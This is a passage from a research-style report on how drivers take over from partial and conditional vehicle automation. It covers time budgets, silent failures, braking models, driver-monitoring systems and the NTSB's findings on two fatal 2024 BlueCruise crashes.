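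### More notice, slower takeovers

Drivers take longer to take over when the time budget is longer. In Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds, 2.05 when they had 4, 2.69 when they had 6 and 3.04 when they had 7. They use the extra time to check the mirrors, adjust the seat or finish what they were doing, so the slower response does not mean that longer notice makes them less capable.

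Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they are motivated to act, an idea borrowed from research on ordinary braking. For example, the shortest average time was 0.87 seconds, when people had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, and the longest was 19.8 seconds, when the car gave them a 60-second countdown.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied takeovers without time pressure. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 miles per hour (113 km/h), with and without another task, and nothing dangerous lay ahead when they were asked to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. Drivers were slower, and their times varied more, when they were busy with another task. *Rolling out the red (and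 green) carpet*, a later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, puts the extra time drivers typically take without time pressure at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on how engaged they are in another task.

The 25.7-second takeover shows that some drivers will wait a long time to respond to a request that does not seem urgent. That driver could almost certainly have acted sooner, so the figure does not mean that cars must give 26 seconds' notice. But if the car uses the same tone to warn of a blocked lane, a driver may realize too late that the request is urgent.

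An observed takeover time is therefore not the minimum a driver needs. A driver who takes over in 3 seconds when 7 are available might have managed it in 2 if necessary, but less well. The observed time also cannot be used to estimate how long a driver needs to take over well, because a hurried driver may act before understanding the scene.

More recent work suggests that drivers use only a small part of any extra notice. In doctoral research reported in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, Sekadakis fitted a regression to published experiments. Each additional second of notice was associated with only 0.11 seconds more takeover time, so ten more seconds would delay the driver's first action by about one second. Results vary among the individual experiments reviewed by Liang and colleagues. In one, mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds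 with 3 seconds' notice to 3.47 with 11, then fell to 3.08 with 15. In another, it was almost the same with 4 and 7 seconds' notice.

Sekadakis's regression contradicts the earlier analysis by Zhang and colleagues on two other points. It associates urgent takeovers with longer takeover times and heavier traffic with shorter ones, while Zhang and colleagues found the reverse. Busy traffic might keep drivers more alert, or the studies with heavy traffic might differ in some other way that the regression doesn't capture. Comparisons within single experiments deserve more weight here because they change one thing at a time. In one that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

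### Fast but rough

The best-known experiment on short notice shows why speed is a poor measure of success. In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The experimenters told them the system was flawless and needed no supervision, and gave them a demanding visual task on a tablet. After about 15 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a crash, and at the same moment the car issued a takeover request. Half the participants had 5 seconds before reaching the crash and half had 7. A separate group drove the same route by hand, without any warning.

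With 5 seconds' notice, drivers who braked first did so after 2.06 seconds on average, and the first deliberate steering came after 2.27 seconds. With 7 seconds' notice, braking began after 3.10 seconds and steering after 3.65 seconds. The group with less notice did better by takeover time alone.

But the drivers given 5 seconds' notice drove worse. More of them braked, and some stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues note that a car in the blind spot could have led to collisions in either group.

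They also measured how much of the tyres' grip each driver used, by combining peak braking and cornering forces into a single acceleration figure. Drivers coming out of automation averaged 6.8 metres per second squared with 5 seconds' notice and 5.7 with 7. Those who had been driving by hand averaged 2.9 and 1.8 respectively. The two extra seconds did not improve this measure by a statistically significant amount, but with 13 to 15 people in each automated group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

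Pipkorn objects that in experiments of this design, the hazard appeared at the same moment as the request. Drivers coming out of automation first had to put their hands back on the wheel, while drivers who were already steering could respond at once. The rougher manoeuvres might therefore come from having less time left rather than from a loss of awareness.

The results of Gold and colleagues allow a rough check of this. Drivers with 7 seconds' notice acted after about 2.9 seconds, which left them 4.1 seconds before the crash site. Manual drivers who saw the crash 5 seconds ahead acted after 1.2 seconds, which left them 3.8 seconds, excluding one driver who had moved before the hazard appeared. The drivers coming out of automation had slightly more time left but used about twice as much of the available grip, which suggests they also understood the scene less well. The comparison is weak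 evidence, though, because the manual group with 5 seconds had only five people in it.

Other work supports treating takeover speed and quality as separate. Sekadakis tested a display that combined visual, audible and tactile cues, and found that drivers recognised the request sooner but took longer to take over. They were also less distracted and came dangerously close to other vehicles less often. In the same data, Sekadakis identified three styles of driving after a takeover. Some drivers were slow and gentle, while others were quick and fairly smooth. A third group had middling takeover times but drove the most erratically, slowing abruptly and unevenly. Ranking drivers by takeover time alone would not single out this group.

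### After the driver has taken over

Drivers need much longer to return to normal driving than to make their first move. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to hold the car steadily in its lane again. The study compared automation that switched off every six minutes with automation that switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more.

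Pipkorn reports that between 5 and 10 seconds after the regular handovers, those drivers looked at the centre of the road about 70 percent of the time, and they stayed near that level. After the handovers triggered by looking away, the figure was 58 percent at first but rose to 80 percent by 15 to 20 seconds. Drivers who were looking elsewhere when control came back thus drove by hand for several seconds with less attention on the road.

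Pipkorn found something similar on public roads. For up to 15 seconds after a takeover request, drivers looked at the road ahead less than in ordinary manual driving. Some of the glances elsewhere may have been useful, such as those to the mirrors or to the instrument panel to check whether the automation was off, but they are still risky if the request comes shortly before a hazard. At 33 metres per second, a car travels about 500 metres in those 15 seconds, and more than a kilometre in the time the drivers in Merat and colleagues' study took to steady their steering.

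### Distances at 120 km/h

The simulator car in Gold and colleagues' experiment was travelling at 33.3 metres per second, so with a 7-second time budget it was 233 metres from the crash when the warning came. The table shows how much of that margin remains for three drivers if the car keeps its speed until they act. The fast driver takes 1.5 seconds and the typical one 2.7 seconds, which is close to the average in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues. The slow driver takes 5.8 seconds, like the slowest one in twenty in the example above.

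| Driver | Takeover time | Distance before acting | Distance left | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.5 s | 50 m | 183 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| Typical | 2.7 s | 90 m | 143 m | 3.9 m/s² |
| Slow | 5.8 s | 193 m | 40 m | 13.9 m/s² |

The fast driver can stop with comfortable braking, and the typical driver has to brake firmly. The slow driver cannot stop in time, because that would take more than the 10 metres per second squared or so that ordinary tyres allow even on a dry road. Braking hard at 6 metres per second squared, this driver would hit the obstacle at about 90 km/h. Steering around it might still be possible, but with about a second left there would be no time to check the next lane.

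The latest moment to start braking follows from the time budget B, the speed v and the deceleration a:

latest braking time = B − v/2a.

At this speed and with hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, v/2a is 2.8 seconds. The driver must therefore start braking within 2.2 seconds of the request with 5 seconds' notice, within 4.2 seconds with 7, and within 7.2 seconds with 10. In Gold and colleagues' study, drivers with 5 seconds' notice first braked after 2.06 seconds on average, which leaves almost no margin.

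If takeover times had the distribution in the earlier example, about 17 percent of drivers would take longer than 7 seconds to take over, and about 2 percent would take longer than 10 seconds. These shares are probably too high for an obvious obstacle, because drivers react faster when they see one. They could be too low for drivers who are asleep or holding something awkward. If the car starts slowing down when it issues the request, all drivers have more time to take over.

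### How much to add

Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget to the takeover time a given driver is likely to need, plus a buffer. The car would predict this takeover time from the traffic, the driver's posture and gaze, and similar signs. A driver holding a tablet in dense traffic would get more notice than one looking at an empty road.

To estimate the buffer, they subtracted the takeover times observed in published experiments from the time budgets those experiments had recommended. The buffer averaged 6.0 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds. On these figures, most of the time budget is for carrying out the manoeuvre and having some room for error, which takeover time does not include.

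The 6-second figure is uncertain, partly because each experiment could support only the time budgets it tested, and several tested just two. One compared 4.5 seconds with 7.5 and recommended 7.5, though an intermediate or longer budget might have been better. The experiments also used different measures of success, some based on safety alone and others partly on efficiency or comfort. Earlier reviews reached broadly similar figures. One concluded that fully distracted drivers need at least 7 seconds, and another that 10 seconds is adequate. The rules for Level 3 cars also use 10 seconds.

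Too much notice may also cause problems. Liang and colleagues argue that results follow an upside-down U, improving as the time budget grows, levelling off, and then slowly getting worse. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, or find it annoying to drive by hand for no visible reason. The first half of this curve is well supported, but the decline is more speculative, because Liang and colleagues drew the curve from a qualitative reading of the literature and call for experiments to measure it. In a study of older people that they cite, participants preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15.

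A personalised time budget also depends on good predictions. If the car underestimates how long a driver will take, the buffer has to cover the difference, and the drivers whose times are hardest to predict are likely to be the slow ones. The car also cannot give more notice than its sensors and maps allow.

### What simulators distort

Nearly all these numbers come from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car. Researchers cannot repeatedly send members of the public who are reading towards a real crash, which Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) give as a main reason for using simulators in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*.

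Expecting the request probably distorts measured takeover times more than anything else does. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), an experiment at Delft University of Technology, each participant went through nine takeovers, and every request came between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes the same pattern, with instructions to take over immediately. These designs are efficient for comparing conditions, but an owner on a quiet motorway may get a request after an hour, or after weeks without one, and won't have been told to expect it.

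In the pooled data, drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request. These effects may overlap, but both are large relative to the overall mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. About 70 percent of the studies tested the same people in several conditions, so many of the averages include practised takeovers.

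Short drives also give drivers little time to become bored or drowsy, and no time to develop the trust that builds up over months of trouble-free use. Gold and colleagues waited a quarter of an hour before making a single takeover request, which was more realistic than most studies but still much shorter than a long commute.

The lack of real danger could push the results the other way, because participants who know that the wreck ahead is only an image may take it less seriously and respond more slowly. Simulated braking and cornering also feel different, which matters when researchers measure how smoothly someone drives. Zhang and colleagues therefore trust simulators more for the direction of an effect than for its size in seconds. They found no clear difference between simple and more elaborate simulators, but they grouped the five real-car studies with the best simulators, so this result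 provides little evidence about real roads.

Results from real cars are mixed. Liang and colleagues recalculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the figure from simulator studies. But these were test cars, whose drivers are paid to watch the road and expect trouble, so the reports may show how quickly a prepared person can act but reveal little about how long someone reading a message would take.

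Pipkorn's experiments come closer to ordinary use. On a test track, drivers who received the request before the hazard came into view generally handled the hazard about as well as those in the comparison drives. On public roads, every participant responded to the request. Pipkorn could not confirm the severe delays and poor manoeuvres reported in simulator studies, and attributes the difference partly to the setting and partly to the earlier request. The participants all worked for Volvo, although not on automated driving, and were using the simulated automation for the first time. The experiments cannot show how people respond to a request after a year of trips with almost no requests.

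## Stepping in when no warning comes

A driver who gets a takeover request knows that they need to take over. A silent failure gives no such warning, so the driver has to see the hazard, conclude that the car won't respond to it, and then act. Someone driving by hand skips the second step because they know they have to brake for a stationary van themselves. But a driver whose car has braked for every vehicle so far has good reason to expect it to brake for the van too.

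### What waiting costs

In the motorway example, suppose the vehicle ahead changes lanes when the broken-down van is 210 metres away. At 30 metres per second, time to collision is then 7 seconds. To stop from speed v within distance d, the car must brake at v²/2d. Distance is speed multiplied by time to collision, so

braking needed = v / (2 × time to collision).

At this speed, that is 15 divided by the number of seconds left. The table compares two drivers who watch the road throughout. One decides to brake on seeing the van, and the other waits to see whether the car will brake. Their reaction times are invented but ordinary.

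| Time since the van appeared | Distance to the van | What happens | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 210 m | The van comes into view | 2.1 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 165 m | The first driver starts braking | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2 s | 150 m | The car would normally start braking, but does not | 3.0 m/s² |
| 3 s | 120 m | The second driver realizes that the car is not braking | 3.8 m/s² |
| 4 s | 90 m | The second driver starts braking | 5.0 m/s² |
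| 5.5 s | 45 m | Stopping now takes all the grip of ordinary tyres on a dry road | 10.0 m/s² |

The second driver has to brake nearly twice as hard as the first. If the second driver hesitated for one more second, the braking needed would rise from 5.0 to 7.5 metres per second squared, while a one-second delay at the start would have added only 0.4.

Real cars also vary in when they start to brake, so a driver can't treat 150 metres as a deadline. The more reliable the car, the longer it seems reasonable to wait. A slight delay is already suspicious in a car that misses one stationary vehicle in ten, but in one that misses one in ten thousand, it more probably means that the car is braking a little later than usual.

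### Looking at the object and hitting it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether drivers who are watching the road will step in. They put 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, in a car that steered itself around a test track behind another car at 70 km/h. After half an hour of highly reliable driving, the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Participants could see the object from a curve 14 seconds before they reached it, but the lead car then hid it until about 3 seconds before impact. To stop in time by braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, a driver had to begin within about 1.4 seconds of the object reappearing. Drivers could also steer around the object, as there was no other traffic.

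In the first experiment, 30 people got brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked for the object by itself. Only one steered before the car braked. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time during the drive, and one was asleep when the object appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake, and Victor and colleagues tried to keep the drivers attentive. Sixteen people read a two-page manual that described the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise. The other 60 had half an hour of training, which included a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle. This training mostly took place in a classroom days earlier. All 76 got reminders if they looked away for too long, and half of the trained group also got them if they took their hands off the wheel for more than 5 seconds.

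| Preparation | Reminders | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes on the road | 7 of 30 |
| Training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 |

The reminders worked as designed. Between 15 and 10 seconds before reaching the object, drivers who got them had their eyes on the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first experiment. But 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) still hit the object. In the group with hands-on-wheel reminders, seven of the nine drivers who crashed had their hands on the wheel leading up to the crash. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the study provides no evidence that having hands on the wheel helped.

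Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realized too late that they needed to act. Others said they had trusted the car or felt that it was in control. One driver in the second experiment had been about to steer but thought the car would go around the bag. People who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object. Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the hazard but wrongly expects the car to handle it. They compare it to badminton partners who each leave the shuttlecock to the other.

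The crash rate on real roads could be much lower, because the participants knew they were in a study, had two experimenters in the car, and faced harmless objects. Two of the five people who crashed in the second experiment said they had deliberately chosen not to intervene. Participants rated their trust after the event, so those who had just hit a rubbish bag might have cited trust to explain the crash. Some drivers may also have looked at the object without registering it.

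In the third experiment, 6 of the 16 drivers who crashed had glanced away from the road at least once in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash. Watching the road still mattered, even though it did not guarantee a response.

The experiments had no comparison group driving by hand. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* made that comparison for three developing hazards. Drivers supervising the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with a shorter time to collision, than when they drove themselves.

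Even if the true crash rate is far below 28 percent, these results count against the claim that a Level 2 car is safe as long as its driver watches the road. Watching helped, since most of the drivers avoided the object. But some who were watching the road with their hands on the wheel, and had recently been trained on this failure, waited for the car to act. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, likewise describe eyes on the road and hands on the wheel as weak indicators of a safe takeover.

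According to Victor and colleagues, carmakers can solve this problem either by building automation that does not rely on the driver or by making it unmistakable that the driver leads and the car assists. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) examines the second option. Its participants drove with a steering wheel that applied force, and faced a simulated failure of the automation to detect a motorcyclist.

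### How evidence builds up before braking

As a car approaches a van, the van's image on the driver's eye grows, slowly at first and then very fast. Psychologists call this looming. The image grows about twelve times as fast at 60 metres as at 210. Dividing the image's growth rate by its current size gives roughly 1 divided by the time to collision, so a driver can sense urgency without estimating distance or speed.

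Looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer, is too slow to see when the object is far away. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a simulated driver whose braking times stopped resembling human ones when the researchers removed the minimum amount of looming it could perceive.

In evidence-accumulation models of braking, the driver adds up noisy evidence from moment to moment and brakes when the total reaches a threshold. Strong looming, the rapid growth of an obstacle's image as the driver closes in on it, raises the total quickly, so the same person reacts sooner in a more urgent situation. Traditional accounts gave each driver a reaction time, perhaps a longer one for an older or unprepared driver.

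Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. Several comparisons favoured accumulation over a fixed delay or a simple looming threshold, but the models did not consistently outperform other kinds. In one study, a model fitted real crashes and near-crashes better when it still counted looming, at a reduced weight, while the driver was looking away. Most of the 28 publications shared an author with the review, and the review excluded takeovers from automation.

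Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, extended one of these models to automation that fails without warning. In their version, drivers respond to looming that they did not expect. The idea comes from predictive processing, a theory that Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, in *Great expectations*, apply to driving. It holds that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to perceive and works to reduce the difference between prediction and reality. The evidence for braking, A, changes at the rate

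dA/dt = k × (actual looming − expected looming) − m + noise,

and the driver brakes when A reaches 1. The gain k sets how strongly unexpected looming counts, and m stands for all other evidence for or against braking. A driver who expects no help from the car expects no looming, so all of it counts. A driver who expects the car to brake subtracts the looming that would occur anyway while the car slowed down, and only the remainder counts as evidence for braking.

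For the van example, take the gain that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues fitted to their data, k = 4.8, and leave out the noise and the very small m. If T is the time to collision at which the driver starts braking, adding up the looming gives

no help expected: ln(7/T) = 1/k, so T = 5.7 s

braking expected from 150 m: ln(5/T) − 2 ln(10/(5 + T)) = 1/k, so T = 2.0 s.

The driver who expects no help starts braking 1.3 seconds after the van appears. For the driver who trusts the car, no evidence builds up during the first two seconds, before the car would normally brake. After that, the difference between what the driver sees and what they expected grows slowly. This driver starts braking after 5 seconds, 60 metres from the van, and must decelerate at about 7.5 metres per second squared to stop.

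These times are only illustrative. According to Bontje and colleagues, an early model of this kind braked too soon behind stationary vehicles, so the first figure is probably too early. The calculation also assumes that the driver knows exactly how the car normally brakes.

To test the model, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues had 49 people follow a van at 100 km/h in a moving-base simulator. They drove first with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed, and then with adaptive cruise control, which failed silently on two of the six occasions when the van braked. Drivers braked later when adaptive cruise control failed than with ordinary cruise control. They braked sooner when the van slowed more sharply, and sooner at the second failure than at the first. But the original predictions had drivers braking 0.7 to 0.9 seconds too late, so the researchers refitted the models to the new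 data.

A rival model was based on the assumption that monitoring lowers arousal and makes drivers less responsive, which was represented by cutting the gain from 4.8 to 1.6. This model reproduced the spread of braking times better than the expectation model and scored better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. But it predicted that the delay would be clearly shorter when the van braked harder, and the data did not confirm this. The expectation model matched the average times without any new parameters. In a questionnaire, 27 of the 49 drivers said they were first alerted when the car did not brake as they had expected, while nine had not noticed a failure at all.

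Both explanations may be partly right, and they call for different remedies. Rousing a drowsy driver could restore the gain, but it would not correct the overreliance of an alert driver who believes the car is about to brake.

### Takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, present ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in everyday traffic. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and after the driver-assistance system switched off. The recordings come from cars running openpilot, open-source software that either controlled the car or recorded the factory system. They excluded turns, lane changes and stops at lights or signs, and analysed 6,206 events in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following traffic.

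In 65.6 percent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, which suggests that drivers started many of these takeovers themselves. It does not mean that most drivers saw trouble coming well in advance. Pressing the brake commonly switches the system off, and the median gap between the driver's action and the disengagement was only 0.08 seconds.

The danger often kept growing after the driver stepped in. In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of them, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

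Some of this narrowing would happen even with adequate braking. Time to collision starts to rise only when the car decelerates, relative to the vehicle ahead, at more than c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. Sustained deceleration at half that rate is enough to avoid a collision. A car closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 25 metres ahead needs a relative deceleration of just over 2 metres per second squared to avoid hitting it. At 3 metres per second squared, the car avoids the collision, but time to collision still falls at first because it would take more than 4 to make it rise immediately. The 78.5 percent therefore can't be read as the share of drivers who acted too late.

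A car should keep assessing the danger after the driver takes over, as Wang and Zhou recommend. Sun and colleagues are developing a model to do this. It estimates a driver's perception, sensitivity to looming and delay from the first steering and pedal movements. In a study with 41 people, it predicted hazardous takeovers earlier than a version that did not adapt to the driver.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical events. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the recorded sensor data left out the vehicle visible on video, included it late or did not match it. These events look most like silent failures, but it's not possible to tell from the recordings whether the factory system had missed the vehicle.

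Like the Autopilot study by Fridman and colleagues, ADAS-TO contains only interventions that happened, so it cannot be used to estimate m, the chance that a driver fails to intervene when needed. It also cannot show how many of the recorded interventions were necessary, because nobody knows what the car would have done without them.

### Showing what the car has detected

If drivers wait because they can't tell whether the car has detected a hazard, a display could mark what it has detected. In the van example, a driver could notice that the van had no marker as soon as it came into view, two seconds before the car would normally have started to brake. This works only if the car usually detects vehicles at that distance. If it normally marks them at 120 metres, a missing marker at 210 metres doesn't indicate a failure.

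In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested such displays on 48 drivers in a simulator. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path as a green line on the road, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver faced six silent failures, in situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. No alarm sounded, but a box could be missing or the green line could run straight through the hazard.

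Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness higher than drivers who saw no display or both the boxes and the planned path, perhaps because the combination was too cluttered. The path, alone or with the boxes, increased trust. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time, which they did in about 85 percent of the failures analysed.

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by raising drivers' awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. The statistical analysis fits this account but does not establish it. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when those who had just avoided a pedestrian may have felt more aware than those who had not. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate direct effect. The participants had also practised a silent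 failure beforehand and then met six more in a single drive, so they had far more reason to distrust the car than an owner who has had months without trouble.

Other studies support displays somewhat more strongly. In an experiment cited by Wang and colleagues, Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023) found that projecting the car's planned path on the windscreen improved responses to silent failures. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises earlier work in which showing the car's planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load.

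Increasing drivers' trust is a doubtful benefit when a car can fail silently, since the drivers who crashed on the Volvo test track were the ones who trusted the car most. A display of detected objects has a different weakness, because a car can detect something and still not brake for it. In the Tempe crash, a box around Elaine Herzberg would have shown the operator that the car had detected something while it was not slowing down.

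## Checking that the driver is watching

A display of what the car has detected does not help a driver who is looking at a phone, so carmakers have put much of their effort into checking the driver. They keep the driver in the supervising role that Level 2 creates and enforce that role with a driver monitoring system. The system uses sensors, usually a camera, to assess whether the driver is attentive, and it issues alerts.

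Every sensor measures attention indirectly, through signs that usually accompany it, such as force on the steering wheel or eyes turned to the windscreen. A driver can produce either sign without paying attention.

### Hands, eyes and timers

The older method measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects none for a while, the car prompts the driver to hold the wheel. Because the sensor detects force rather than touch, it may miss a hand resting on the rim, and it registers a nudge from a knee as if it were a hand.

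Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people new to partial automation through a month with a Tesla Model 3, whose Autopilot relied on torque sensing at the time. In about half of the mildest alerts for which the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. Drivers ended 126 of 3,858 alerts by moving the wheel with something other than their hands. Some cars instead have touch sensors in the rim, which detect contact but not whether the driver is steering.

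A camera gives more direct information. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the two BlueCruise crashes of 2024, describes one such system. On most roads, BlueCruise requires hands on the wheel and checks both steering torque and gaze. On certain mapped motorways, drivers may take their hands off, and the car then checks only gaze. A camera on the steering column estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, instrument panel, centre screen or footwell. The system counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windscreen.

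If a driver looking at the centre screen does not look at the road for 5 seconds, the car shows a message and sounds a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert the driver can feel. Finally, the car brakes by itself to 10 km/h, or to a stop if it cannot detect the lane lines. This is a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car's fallback when no driver takes over. It comes last partly because a car that stops in a motorway lane is itself a hazard.

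Mueller and colleagues describe a similar sequence in Autopilot, with an added penalty. The car first showed a flashing light and a text message, then sounded one tone, then two. If the driver did nothing, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip. The lockout is meant for drivers who ignore alerts that have no consequences.

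The rule for resetting the timer matters as much as the timer's length. In the Fords that crashed, a single 0.2-second glance at the road could restart the 5-second count. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and then glanced at the road for 0.2 seconds would spend 96 percent of the trip looking away without getting an alert.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

Something similar happened in San Antonio. At 9:48 pm, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 120 km/h in the centre lane of a lit, nearly empty motorway with a limit of 113 km/h. A Honda was stopped in the same lane. Its driver was very drunk, but investigators could not establish why the car had stopped. The road was straight enough for the Ford driver to have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds before the crash, and another driver had changed lanes in time to avoid it shortly before. The Ford hit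 the Honda at full speed, killing the Honda's driver.

Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. The emergency braking was switched on but never detected a hazard. The adaptive cruise control was not designed to slow down for the Honda, because above 65 miles per hour (105 km/h) it does not respond to any vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford set this limit to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual does not mention it.

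The camera recorded where the driver was looking in the last five seconds. The table also shows the distance to the Honda at the start of each glance and how hard the car would have had to brake from there to stop in time.

| Time to impact | Driver looks at | For | Distance | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 167 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 3.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | 120 m | 4.6 m/s² |
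| 3.2 s | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 107 m | 5.2 m/s² |
| 1.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | 53 m | 10.5 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 40 m | 13.9 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m | over 80 m/s² |

The first look at the road came only just early enough to stop. A driver who noticed the Honda then and took 1.5 seconds to react would have had to brake at about 8 metres per second squared. By the second look, even instant braking would have been too late.

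Less than half a second is also a short time to notice something unexpected. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people could spot a hazard in under half a second of driving footage when half of the scenes contained one. When only 1 percent of scenes contained a hazard, people missed 57 percent of the sudden, obvious ones.

The driver never glanced at the screen for longer than the 2-second maximum that US guidelines recommend for in-car devices, and each look at the road restarted the timer. The system classed the driver as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

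The system had issued alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after the driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds. At the second alert, the car was about 267 metres from the Honda, and the driver could have stopped in time by braking hard at any point in the next 5 seconds. The driver probably looked up long enough to silence the alert and then went back to the navigation screen, which was showing the way to a charging station.

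The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and attributed it to overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors. It also found that a timer does not effectively counter distraction if brief glances can reset it.

### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on a motorway in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. One car had broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help.

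In this case the camera recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. But a picture it took two seconds before impact shows the driver holding a dark rectangular object, apparently a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a volunteer in the same position in a similar car and found that whenever the volunteer looked at a phone held near the top of the wheel, the system recorded them as looking at the road.

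The phone was only part of the problem. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, roughly twice the legal limit of 0.08. Cannabis may have worsened the impairment. The car was also travelling at 117 km/h through roadworks where the speed limit was 72 km/h.

The stopped cars came into view about 160 metres ahead, or possibly later, because a car in front may have hidden them until it swerved. At the Ford's speed, even a sober driver with a clear view would have had about 2.4 seconds to start braking hard, compared with 6.2 seconds at the speed limit. The Ford's sensors registered the obstacle as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact.

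The probable cause was the driver's impairment and distraction, which the NTSB again linked to overreliance. The NTSB also faulted Ford for letting BlueCruise run at such a speed. The car could adjust its cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers could leave this function off or set it to allow 20 miles per hour over it.

Better gaze monitoring might have detected the driver's phone use, but it would not have detected alcohol impairment, because Ford designed the camera system to detect only distraction. Because alcohol was involved, the Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence than the San Antonio crash of how partial automation affects an ordinary driver.

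### Ford's reply

A Ford spokesperson said the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Ford told regulators that its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse (Jacobs, *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*).

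This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the NTSB's objection to the timer's design. In San Antonio the timer worked as Ford had designed it to.

Ford also had early signs that drivers would struggle. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes company documents from 2018 and 2019 reporting that some test drivers stopped paying attention or failed to respond to warnings. Ford says it improved the graphics and messages before the launch and has seen no sign of confusion since.

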